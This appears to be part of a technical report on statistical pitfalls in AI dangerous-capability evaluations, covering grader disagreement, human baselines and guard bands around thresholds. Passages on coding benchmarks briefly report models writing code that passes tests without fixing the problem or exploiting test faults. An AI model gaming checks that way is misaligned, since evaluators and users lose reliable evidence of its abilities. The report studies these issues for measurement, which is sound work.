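
For normally distributed errors, the highest of *n* measurements exceeds the true score by *c_n* standard deviations on average, where *c_n* is 0.56 for two measurements, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With a standard deviation of 5 points, which is typical of a 100-task test with scores near 50%, the highest of four results is about 5 points too high on average. If a model's true score is 45% and the threshold is 50%, a single measurement would reach the threshold about 16% of the time, but at least one of four would reach it about 50% of the time.

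The bias is this large only when the measurements have similar true scores. If one heavily elicited run has a true score of 45% and three weaker runs have true scores of 30%, the first will almost always score highest, and the bias falls to about 0.1 points. The objection therefore applies mainly to a developer that tries many similar setups and keeps the best result.

The remedy is to repeat the highest-scoring setup on fresh tasks and use only the new score, as with a grader picked from many candidates. If the repeat must also reach 50%, the model with a true score of 45% would trigger safeguards about 8% of the time instead of 50%.

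But a simple repeat would also clear too many dangerous models. A model with a true score of 52% would score below 50% on a second 100-task test about a third of the time. A more cautious developer could use 400 fresh tasks, which halves the standard deviation to 2.5 points, and cancel the alarm only if the new score is below about 46%, where the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is below the threshold. This repeat would clear the model with a true score of 52% less than 1% of the time, and the model with a true score of 45% about 64% of the time.

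Luck can affect single tasks as well. In one analysis, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts. If a model has a 5% chance of succeeding by fluke, it will succeed at least once in five attempts about 23% of the time, but at least twice only about 2% of the time. However, the stricter rule can also miss real ability. A model that can solve a task on one attempt in five would succeed fewer than two times in five attempts about 74% of the time, even though an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

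### Lenient graders

A lenient grader can also produce the highest result. In the invented example, the highest score is 58%, from the automated grader, but human graders scored the same 100 answers at 49%. The precautionary argument doesn't favour the higher score, because both scores come from the same elicitation. The 12 answers that only the automated grader passed are evidence of the capability only if they are correct.

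Someone therefore has to read the 12 disputed answers, along with the transcripts of the model's steps, which takes much less work than another full evaluation. If all 12 are wrong, the highest credible score is 49%, but if even one is right and the human graders' own passes hold up, the score reaches 50% and the model has crossed the threshold. The reader can also check the transcripts for signs that the model found a leaked solution or exploited a fault in the test instead of doing the task.

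Reviewers should check failures too. If they read only the successes, their corrections can only lower the score. A model may have failed because it refused the task, a tool crashed or time ran out, and these failures are weak evidence that it lacks the ability. McFadyen and colleagues, for example, reran every attempt in which a single response had exceeded their 90-minute limit.

Even if the reviewers confirm the 49% score, it is a lower bound on the model's capability. On the precautionary view, the developer should try stronger elicitation or add safeguards rather than treat 49% as proof that the model is safe.

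### The cost of false alarms

Needless safeguards can delay work and use a lot of computing power. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards after a security incident and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to the newly secured systems first, which suggests that the restrictions had interrupted some of that work too.

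The security incident accounts for some of these burdens, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that further evaluations confirmed the alarm about Astra. But a false alarm could have led to many of the same restrictions. Whether the precaution is justified depends on how much more harm would come from missing a dangerous model than from needless safeguards. If a miss would do 50 times as much harm, the developer should act once there is more than about a 2% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If it would do only four times as much, the chance should exceed 20%. A developer can also reduce the burden by using temporary safeguards while it repeats the test and reads the transcripts.

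The rule also gives developers a reason to test less, because another run can raise the highest score but never lower it. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could stop after one weak attempt and truthfully report its highest result. Preventing this would require the developer to commit to a minimum number of runs and a minimum level of elicitation before seeing any scores.

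## Whether disagreement is error or a difference in what is measured

The six views differ on why two measurements of a model disagree. An evaluator who sets a tolerance or applies a correction assumes that both methods measure the same capability and that at least one does so inaccurately. On the psychometric view, each method may instead be accurate but measure something different. In that case, a tolerance would hide a real difference, and a correction would turn a good measurement of one thing into a poor measurement of another.

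Suppose the 12 answers that only the automated grader passed in the original invented example are all laboratory plans. If the human graders overlooked steps that were there, the scores differ because of error, and more careful marking would bring the scores closer together. If instead the automated grader checked whether each plan contained the required steps, while the human graders judged whether it would work, both could be right, and more careful marking would leave the 9-point gap unchanged. The developer would then have to decide whether its threshold applies to plans that contain the required steps or to plans that would work.

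Repeating each measurement helps to tell these cases apart, because random error changes from one repeat to the next. If method A correlates with its own repeat at *r_AA*, method B does so at *r_BB*, and the two methods correlate with each other at *r_AB*, then the correlation between the underlying quantities is about:

ρ = *r_AB* / √(*r_AA* × *r_BB*)

Suppose two graders each mark the same answers twice, and each grader's two sets of marks correlate at 0.8. If the two graders' marks correlate with each other at 0.76, ρ is 0.95, and random error accounts for nearly all the scatter between them. If they correlate at only 0.48, ρ is 0.6, and the graders are probably responding to different things.

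Like any correlation, the formula misses a constant bias. It also makes a mistake that a grader repeats every time look like a real difference in what is measured. Automated graders are especially prone to repeating their mistakes, so evaluators also need to find out why the verdicts differ.

### Code that passes tests but fails review

In March 2026, METR published a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI models fix reported problems in open-source software and automated tests check the fixes. Four maintainers, who decide what code a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

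The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated 68% as the highest acceptance rate that code could achieve in this review, so it divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the automated score was 34.9 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterwards.

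These gaps imply that the tests passed roughly 58% of the models' attempts and that the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The maintainers' reluctance to accept even merged code therefore accounts for about 11 of the 35 points. It would account for all 35 only if they had accepted about 39% of the human changes. With 47 changes, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be between about 16 and 29 points, so noise in the reviews is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

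A more forgiving criterion gave a similar result. The maintainers estimated how close each change was to being fit to merge, and they put about 85% of the human changes at least 80% of the way there. By that standard, the automated score was still 23.8 points too high before any adjustment.

The 68% reflects more than noise, though. The maintainers worked without some of their usual automated checks, and the problems were old, so a project's standards could have changed since it merged the original code. METR could have measured disagreement directly by having two maintainers review the same changes. One project had two maintainers in the study, but METR divided the changes between them.

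The maintainers' reasons for rejecting code are more informative than the size of the gap. Some changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke something else, which points to error, because the tests should have caught code that doesn't work. Rejections for poor quality, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions, reflect a difference in what the tests and the maintainers were measuring.

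The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained many more acceptances than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more code that passed the tests without working. With Claude 4 Opus, the main change was that fewer submissions failed the tests and more were rejected for quality alone. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved the quality. A developer who estimated one correction from the first two models would have applied it to later models whose code had different faults.

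The reasons also determine how much the gap matters for a dangerous capability. An attacker doesn't need code that follows a project's style rules, so an evaluator of hacking ability should count a working but ugly program as a success. A program that passes weak tests and then fails in use should count as a failure. Replacing the automated score with the maintainers' verdict would correct the result for the second program, but it would also count the first as a failure.

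METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better prompting might also have solved many of the quality problems, so part of the gap may come from weak elicitation. The study covers one benchmark and one agent setup, and the maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written changes. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but warns against reading a 60% score as the ability to resolve 60% of real software problems.

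Newer models have also produced fixes that satisfy tests without solving the problem. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious security flaws. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or added fragile code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The disagreement between the tests and the human experts is error rather than a difference in purpose, because both were supposed to establish whether the flaw was gone.

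### Tests that are too strict

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any code that failed the automated tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failed changes covering 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This mostly supports the assumption, but with only 27 problems, the true share of problems where the tests reject a valid fix could be as high as 19%.

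OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports a much larger fault in a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five software engineers separately reviewed each one. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

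Many of the broken tasks made models look weaker than they were. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so correct code failed. Some instructions led models towards the wrong behaviour. But other tests checked so little that incomplete code could pass. The engineers identified this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents found it in only 4.1%.

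OpenAI also reports that the best pass rate on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 percentage points, so at least 10 points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some of those passes may be deserved, but they are poor evidence of skill.

These faults are errors by the benchmark's own standard, since its tests should show whether the code does what the instructions ask. But they are hard to correct statistically. Strict tests can fail a strong model's unexpected solution, while weak tests can pass an incomplete one, so the net bias could change direction as models improve. Repairing or removing the faulty tasks is therefore safer than subtracting a fixed number of points.

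### Warnings followed by harmful content

Two joint tests by members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science compared automated graders with people. The graders mostly judged whether models behaved safely rather than how capable they were, but the results are useful evidence on why graders disagree.

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. A third language model and human annotators both judged whether each response was acceptable. The model's labels differed from the annotators' for more than 5% of responses in six languages. The rates were 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, and between 6.7% and 8.9%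 in Korean, French and Farsi.

The most common reason for disagreement was that a response began with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named man and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The model listed the conditions for a successful test and recommended getting legal advice. The automated grader accepted the response as factual and noted the warning. The human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the user to go ahead.

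If the rule is that a response must not help someone invade another person's privacy, the automated grader made a mistake that a clearer instruction might prevent. But some of its verdicts consistently followed a narrower rule. The Cantonese annotators found that it accepted encouragement of harmful ideas as long as the response contained no detailed steps. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model gives usable instructions might prefer that rule.

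The human annotators hadn't settled every question either. They sometimes changed their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again, and most languages had few annotators to check each other's work. Vij and colleagues ask for clearer guidance on whether a detailed factual description of a crime counts as enabling it. Local law also complicated matters, since a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* no longer tested for a violation in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

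The institutes then tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information, and two language models graded each agent's reasoning, actions and final response. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The averages were about 23% and 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

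Both graders were usually more lenient than people, although in Mandarin they were stricter. A pass in this exercise meant the agent had behaved safely, so leniency made the agents look safer than they were. In a capability test, where a pass means success at a dangerous task, a lenient grader would tend to cause false alarms. The disagreement rates don't show how lenient the graders were overall, because they also include overly strict verdicts.

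Some disagreement came from agents that began a malicious task and then paused to ask for clarification. Human graders failed them because they had already started, while some automated graders passed them because they hadn't finished. A rule for scoring partial compliance would settle these cases, but no tolerance can show which rule is right.

Other disagreements were plain errors. The automated graders classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Another grader identified that the agent had begun the task but still recorded an outright refusal. The instructions required graders to determine whether each task was malicious, which the evaluators already knew, and this made the first kind of error more likely. France's institute wrote alternative instructions without this question, which should remove one source of error.

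Some tasks were ambiguous even to people. For example, it was unclear whether an agent is allowed to send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Annotators could mark a case as impossible to assess, and some did so more readily than others. The automated graders didn't have this option, and the evaluators left the cases marked this way out of the disagreement rates. The published rates may therefore understate how often the correct verdict was unclear.

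### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Two 2026 studies measured how much AI helps novices with biology, using overlapping sets of mid-2025 models that included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used questions and computer-based problems, while Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial described earlier.

| | Questions and computer tasks | Laboratory trial |
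|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Result with the internet only | about 5% correct | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Result with AI as well | over 17% correct | 5.2% completed the core tasks |
| Estimated benefit | 4.16 times (2.63 to 6.87) | 1.42 times for a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

In the last row, 4.16 is a ratio of odds and 1.42 is a ratio of success rates, so they can't be compared directly. If the starting success rate is 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 raises it by a factor of about 3.6, with a range of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. That range barely overlaps with the laboratory range, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but the gap is smaller than it appears from the published figures.

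The laboratory result is also weaker evidence of no benefit than it first appears. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, calls completing all three core tasks the trial's most demanding measure. Someone whom AI helped with only one task still counted as a failure on this measure. So few people completed all three that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of doing so.

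The AI group did better on less demanding measures. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference was just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A model may therefore help people start laboratory work and make progress in it without yet helping them finish it.

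Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between their trial and question-based tests. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. If so, benchmarks and trials measure different things. Alternatively, the participants may have used the models poorly, so that the trial understated what novices more skilled at using them could achieve. For example, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, people who used AI more heavily were no more successful at cell culture.

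The question-based study supports the view that novices fail to use some of a model's ability even before any laboratory work begins. On a molecular biology test, models working alone scored 49.2% at best, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. However, novices with AI did better than the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam.

METR (2026), written by one of the trial's co-authors, explains that such trials measure a model's capability combined with the participants' skill in using it. A laboratory trial therefore differs from a benchmark in two ways, since it adds both a human user and physical work. Only the human user is added when models alone are compared with model-assisted novices on the same questions.

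A later analysis of the trial's records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), shows more clearly where people failed in the cloning task. Participants had to choose DNA fragments and a method before joining the fragments in the laboratory. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used an unsuitable combination and another four used an unsuitable method.

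That left 29 people with a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had plans that could not have worked. The models had often given them wrong advice on decisions that required no manual skill. Poor laboratory technique therefore explains less of the trial's result than it seemed to, and a test of complete plans might have predicted many of the failures.

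According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. But they still have difficulty with complete plans. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark of cloning design, GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6% overall. It left 14 of 50 protocol-development tasks unsolved even after ten attempts, rarely because it lacked basic knowledge. Models could often simulate single operations but could not reliably combine them into a working design.

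A model can score high on knowledge questions and low on complete plans, and both scores can be accurate. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* raises a similar concern about benchmarks built from published charts and images, which may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory data. An evaluator who averaged such results as noisy measurements of "biology ability" would lose information about where a model still fails.

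### Human baselines

Human baselines also contain both kinds of disagreement. Testing a small group leaves sampling error, which testing more people would reduce. In a sample report by McCaslin and colleagues, experts average 62%, with a confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 58% could therefore be above or below the true expert average.

Changing the conditions experts work under, by contrast, changes what the baseline measures. Suppose the experts in the invented example scored 50% with 20 minutes for each task, but would have scored 60% with two hours. The model's automated score of 58% is above the first baseline and below the second, even if both are perfectly precise. A threshold of "expert performance" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer states how long the experts have.

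*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with AI scored 27.7% on a virology test, while experts without it scored 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the study gave novices ample time, including up to 13 hours for its most involved tasks. The experts might have done better with more time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) combines human results from task sets with different rules. On HCAST, people worked until they reached a target score. On RE-Bench, they had eight hours to score as highly as possible and could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. Participants for both sets came from the same pool and had the same incentives, so differences in recruitment or pay wouldn't explain a gap between the two sets of results.

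Results also depend on who takes part and how often they attend. Hong and colleagues recruited people around Boston with little laboratory experience. About 81% were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects, so they may not resemble the people a developer worries about. In the internet group, participants with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture. Of everyone recruited to that group, 55.3% succeeded at the task, compared with 62.5% of those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

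Experts predicted the baseline poorly. The trial's planners assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, and a survey of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12.0%, but the actual figure was 6.6%. Novices did much better at cell culture than the planners had expected, however, so lowering every estimate wouldn't have fixed the problem.

The effect of pay is less clear. Hong and colleagues paid by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study protocol. In the question-based study, most people who did the written tasks were hourly staff who got no reward for good performance. This gave them little reason to cheat, but perhaps also less reason to try hard. Neither study varied pay while keeping the people and tasks the same. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a baseline from poorly motivated or poorly supported people could be too low, which would overstate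 a model's risk. They ask developers to report at least how much time people had and what resources they could use.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

For disagreements between graders, an evaluator could find the cause in three steps:

1. Have each grader mark the disputed answers again without seeing the earlier verdicts. Any disagreement that disappears was probably random error.
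2. Give every grader the same detailed rule, including how to treat warnings, partial success and poor style. Any disagreement that disappears now came from different criteria.
3. Test the remaining answers in practice, for example by running the code in a secure copy of the target system. This shows which graders were wrong about whether an answer works.

Suppose three of the 15 mismatches in the original invented example disappear at the first step and seven at the second. Differing criteria are then the largest cause of disagreement, and the developer should choose the rule that fits its threshold before calculating a bias. If ten disappear at the first step instead, collecting repeated verdicts is the better remedy.

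A laboratory experiment needs to vary the plan and the person who carries it out. Rodriguez and colleagues' figures give a rough prediction for the cloning task. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 38% had a workable plan, and 41% of those succeeded. If a trained technician with a correct plan would succeed 95% of the time, and if planning and manual skill are separate obstacles, the expected success rates are:

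| | Novice does the laboratory work | Technician does the laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Novice plans with AI | 16% | 36% |
| Evaluator supplies a correct plan | 41% | 95% |

Only the 16% is an observed result. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, because people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Assigning correct plans at random would test this. Adding a group of skilled AI users who plan with the same model would show how much poor elicitation lowers novices' success.

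If a planning benchmark measures what it should, higher scores on it should lead to more successes when technicians carry out the plans. Suppose a newer model raised the share of workable plans from 38% to 90%. Technicians following the novices' plans should then succeed about 86% of the time, and the novices themselves about 37%. If the novices' rate stayed near 16%, the benchmark would be missing something that matters for misuse, and recalibrating its scores would not fix that.

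*ABC-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could write instructions for a laboratory robot, then had o4-mini guide a physical DNA assembly. The robot handled the liquids, and a human assistant gave the model photographs and information about the samples. This setup removes much of the manual skill from the comparison, but a single assembly can't show how often the method works.

Full experiments take longer than most releases allow. According to METR, the trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment that took 18 days from first access to final report. METR proposes running trials about twice a year to check the faster benchmarks. Between trials, a developer would have to assume that benchmark scores still predict laboratory results. That assumption is least certain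 when a new model removes an obstacle that stopped earlier users.

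## How the size of the tolerance changes a threshold decision

Even if two methods measure the same capability, the six views differ on whether good overall agreement means the methods will give the same verdict at the threshold. An evaluator who accepts an automated grader because its kappa is high, or because it matches experts as often as they match each other, assumes they will. On the decision-based view, whether they do depends on how close the model is to the threshold.

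In the invented example, the automated grader gives the heavily elicited run 58%, the human experts give it 49%, and the threshold is 50%. A developer might use the automated score if the two scores differ by no more than the tolerance, and the experts' score otherwise. With a tolerance of 10 points, the 9-point gap counts as agreement, so the developer uses the 58% and the model crosses the threshold. With a tolerance of 5 points, the developer uses the experts' 49%, and the same model with the same answers falls below the threshold.

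A stricter tolerance is not always safer. Here it means the developer doesn't have to add safeguards. If the automated grader had given 49% and the experts 58%, a tolerance of 5 would have required safeguards and a tolerance of 10 would not. Under this rule the tolerance only determines which grader's score is used, so its effect on safety depends on which grader is more lenient and which is right.

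### Models close to the threshold

If two unbiased measurements of the same model have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each measurement has a chance *p* of reaching 50%, the chance that they lead to opposite decisions is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

| True score | Pairs of scores within 10 points | Pairs with opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84% | less than 0.01% |
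| 40% | 84% | 4% |
| 45% | 84% | 27% |
| 48% | 84% | 45% |
| 50% | 84% | 50% |

A tolerance of 10 points is harmless for the model at 30%, but for the model at 50%, the second measurement is as likely to contradict the first verdict as to confirm it. An evaluator who looked only at the gaps between scores would miss this difference, because the gaps are equally large in every row.

Tightening the tolerance reduces opposite verdicts but does not eliminate them, and the developer has to reject more pairs. For a model exactly at the threshold, 42% of the pairs within 10 points of each other give opposite verdicts. With a tolerance of 5 points, that share falls to 26%, but the developer has to reject 48% of all pairs. With a tolerance of 2 points, it falls to 11%, but the developer has to reject 78% of all pairs.

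When a grader is biased, the scores most likely to lead to a wrong decision lie mostly on one side of the threshold. The automated grader in the ten-model case scored models 6 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If experts would give a model 45%, that grader has a 58% chance of putting it above the threshold. At 40%, the chance is still 21%. But if experts would give a model 51%, the grader has only an 8% chance of putting it below.

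The rule suggested earlier requires human grading whenever the limits of agreement around an automated score include the threshold. Under that rule, the experts would grade any run that the automated grader scored between about 46% and 66%. The 58% falls in that range, so they would have graded this run whatever the tolerance.

### High agreement with different verdicts

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on the same material. Its subject is how well 30 publicly available AI agents were engineered. That differs from dangerous capabilities, but the scoring has a similar structure. Three language-model judges rate up to 40 features of each agent, such as whether its runs have a limit, from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then turn the ratings into a level from 0 to 7. Some features act as gates, so a low rating on one keeps the agent at a low level regardless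 of its other ratings.

Naik and colleagues compared two assessments of 22 agents that used different panels of judges and different dossiers (the selections of code and documentation that the judges see). Krippendorff's alpha for the ratings was 0.81, just above the customary cutoff of 0.800. The two assessments gave the same final level to only 11 agents, and kappa for the levels was 0.09, no better than chance. When a new panel rated all 30 agents from the same dossiers, alpha was 0.89 and 27 levels matched.

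The change of dossier explains most of the difference. Judges had to abstain when a feature might be in a file they hadn't seen, and a feature without at least two accepted ratings counted as unassessed. Alpha covered only the 647 of 871 features that both panels had rated. But an unassessed gate feature left the level undetermined, and the published level was then the lowest one possible. More than half of the 219 differences between the two assessments involved a feature that only one panel had rated, and these differences changed levels without lowering alpha.

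A capability evaluation could fail in the same way if one grader saw a full transcript and another saw a shortened one. The graders might agree on every answer they both marked and still reach different totals because they abstained on different answers. Evaluators should therefore give both graders the same evidence and report agreement on the final verdict as well as the ratings.

The gates also made the levels fragile. Nine agents were at level 1 because of a single low rating on a safety feature. When Naik and colleagues varied the scoring weights and related settings at random 2,000 times, at most one final level changed. When they also varied the gate thresholds, half the trials changed ten or more of the 30 levels. With only 22 pairs, the true share of levels that change with the dossier and panel could be from 28% to 72%, but even 28% would be too high for a decision about safeguards.

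A smaller study also found closer agreement on scores than on verdicts. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how language models behave under pressure, for example whether a model keeps to a sound criticism after the user claims special expertise. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations from 1 to 5, and five people scored each of 50 scenarios as a check. The human and automated scores correlated at 0.84 and were within one point of each other 84% of the time. But when Petrova and Burden sorted the scores into pass (4 or more), borderline (3) and fail (2 or less), the human and automated categories matched in only 70% of scenarios.

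A one-point difference hardly affects the correlation, but it can turn a pass into a borderline result. Petrova and Burden deliberately included 30 scenarios that the automated grader had scored 3 or 4, on either side of the pass mark, so the 70% agreement probably understates how often the categories would match across the whole benchmark of 904 scenarios. It may still overstate agreement on close cases. If all 15 mismatches were among those 30 scenarios, the categories matched in only half of them.

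People also disagreed with each other most on borderline cases, where their scores had a standard deviation of 1.01, compared with 0.33 for failures. Petrova and Burden conclude that the automated grader is well calibrated. That is a reasonable basis for ranking models by their average score over hundreds of scenarios, but not for relying on the grader's verdict in a close case. People and the grader also usually gave different reasons for a low score. The faults they identified in a response overlapped at only 0.11, on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap.

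### Guard bands

Engineers face the same problem when they inspect products against a limit. They usually set a guard band, a margin between the limit and the measured value at which they act. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains how to set one. In metrology, the study of measurement, "tolerance" means the range of values a product is allowed to have, so a tolerance limit corresponds to a capability threshold, not to an agreement tolerance.

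Without a guard band, an inspector accepts any product that measures within the limit. If the measured value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%. Moving the acceptance limit inwards reduces the chance of accepting a bad product but means rejecting more good ones.

For a developer, the bad product is a model that has crossed the threshold. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a model whose true score is exactly 50% will score below some value *A* 5% of the time, where:

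*A* = 50 − 1.645 × 5 ≈ 41.8

The guard band is then 8.2 points wide, so only scores under about 41.8% count as safely below the threshold. The lightweight test's 44% falls inside the band, so the developer can't treat the model as safe. If the score were unbiased and the developer knew nothing else about the model, a result of 44% would mean about a 12% chance that the true score was 50% or more. The experts' 49% would mean a 42% chance.

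Those figures make the lightweight test look better than it is, because weak elicitation makes its scores too low on average. OIML assumes that the inspector has already corrected for any known bias, and without that correction a guard band that covers only scatter offers little protection. If a grader marked every model 9 points too low, a model with a true score of 52% would score below 41.8% about 40% of the time, compared with 2% for an unbiased grader. The 28% alert score calculated earlier for lightweight tests comes from applying the same guard band and then subtracting an average shortfall of 14 points.

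The multiplier of 1.645 also applies only if the developer knows the standard deviation. In one of OIML's examples, a laboratory testing livestock for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter, estimated its standard deviation from only ten samples, so it used a multiplier of 1.83 from the *t* distribution. A developer that had estimated its standard deviation of 5 points from ten repeated runs would need a guard band of about 9.2 points, and only scores under 40.8% would count as safe.

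A guard band can also go on the other side of the limit, to protect against false accusations. OIML describes police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded a limit of 100 kilometres per hour. Their radar has a standard deviation of 2%, so they issue tickets only at about 107 kilometres per hour or more. By the same reasoning, a regulator that wanted to be 95% sure a model had crossed the 50% threshold would need a score of about 58.2%. The automated grader's 58% falls just short of that, even before anyone corrects its bias.

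Which side of the threshold the guard band is on also affects how carefully developers measure. If a developer has to show that its model is below the threshold, a noisy test widens the guard band and makes safeguards more likely, so the developer has a reason to test well. If a regulator instead has to show that the model is above the threshold, noise helps the developer by making safeguards less likely.

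*Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, then the global association for laboratory accreditation, puts a guard band on each side of the threshold, which gives four results. Each band is normally as wide as the expanded uncertainty, usually two standard deviations, which would be 10 points here. Scores below 40% would be a pass, scores from 40% to 50% a conditional pass, scores from 50% to 60% a conditional fail, and anything higher a fail. The invented example's scores of 44%, 49% and 58% would all be conditional. These categories describe the evidence better than "crossed" or "not crossed", but the developer still needs to know what to do with a conditional result.

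*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests further testing with a larger sample when a confidence interval overlaps the threshold. The experts' 49% has a 95% interval of about 39% to 59%, so it would call for more testing. The paper also suggests setting the threshold well below expert level, for instance halfway to it. With experts at 50%, the threshold would be 25%, and all three scores would be far above it. This margin allows for unreliable safeguards and progress between evaluations as well as measurement error, so a developer should state it separately from the guard band.

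Guard bands cause many false alarms when models cluster near the threshold. The table assumes 1,000 models with true scores spread evenly between 30% and 70%, so half have crossed a threshold of 50%. The standard deviation of a measured score is 5 points with 100 tasks and 2.5 points with 400.

| Rule | Missed crossings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, no guard band | 50 | 50 |
| 100 tasks, 8.2-point guard band | 3 | 208 |
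| 400 tasks, no guard band | 25 | 25 |
| 400 tasks, 4.1-point guard band | 1 | 104 |

With 100 tasks, the guard band prevents 47 misses and adds 158 false alarms. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the false alarms and reduces the misses, so adding tasks, when feasible, is better than widening the margin. If most models were far below the threshold, all of these rules would produce far fewer false alarms.

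The table also shows why an average error rate is a poor guide to a single model. With 100 tasks and no guard band, the verdict is wrong for 10% of models overall, but the chance of error is 42% for a model that scores 49%. ILAC calls the average the global risk and the chance of error for one item the specific risk, which is what a developer needs when deciding about one new model. ILAC warns that an instrument can meet a global limit of 2% and still have a specific risk close to 50%.

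### The relative cost of each mistake

A 5% risk of missing a crossing is a convention too, and the developer can replace it with a judgment about costs. Let *q* be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, *M* the cost of a missed crossing and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *qM*, and adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*F*. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when:

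*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the score is unbiased with a standard deviation of σ, and the developer has no other information, this gives a guard band of:

*w* = σ × Φ⁻¹[*M* / (*F* + *M*)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 95% becomes 1.645. With σ at 5 points and the threshold at 50%:

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Chance of a crossing that justifies safeguards | Guard band | Score at which to act |
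|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% | 4.2 | 45.8% |
| 19 times | 5% | 8.2 | 41.8% |
| 50 times | 2% | 10.3 | 39.7% |
| 99 times | 1% | 11.6 | 38.4% |

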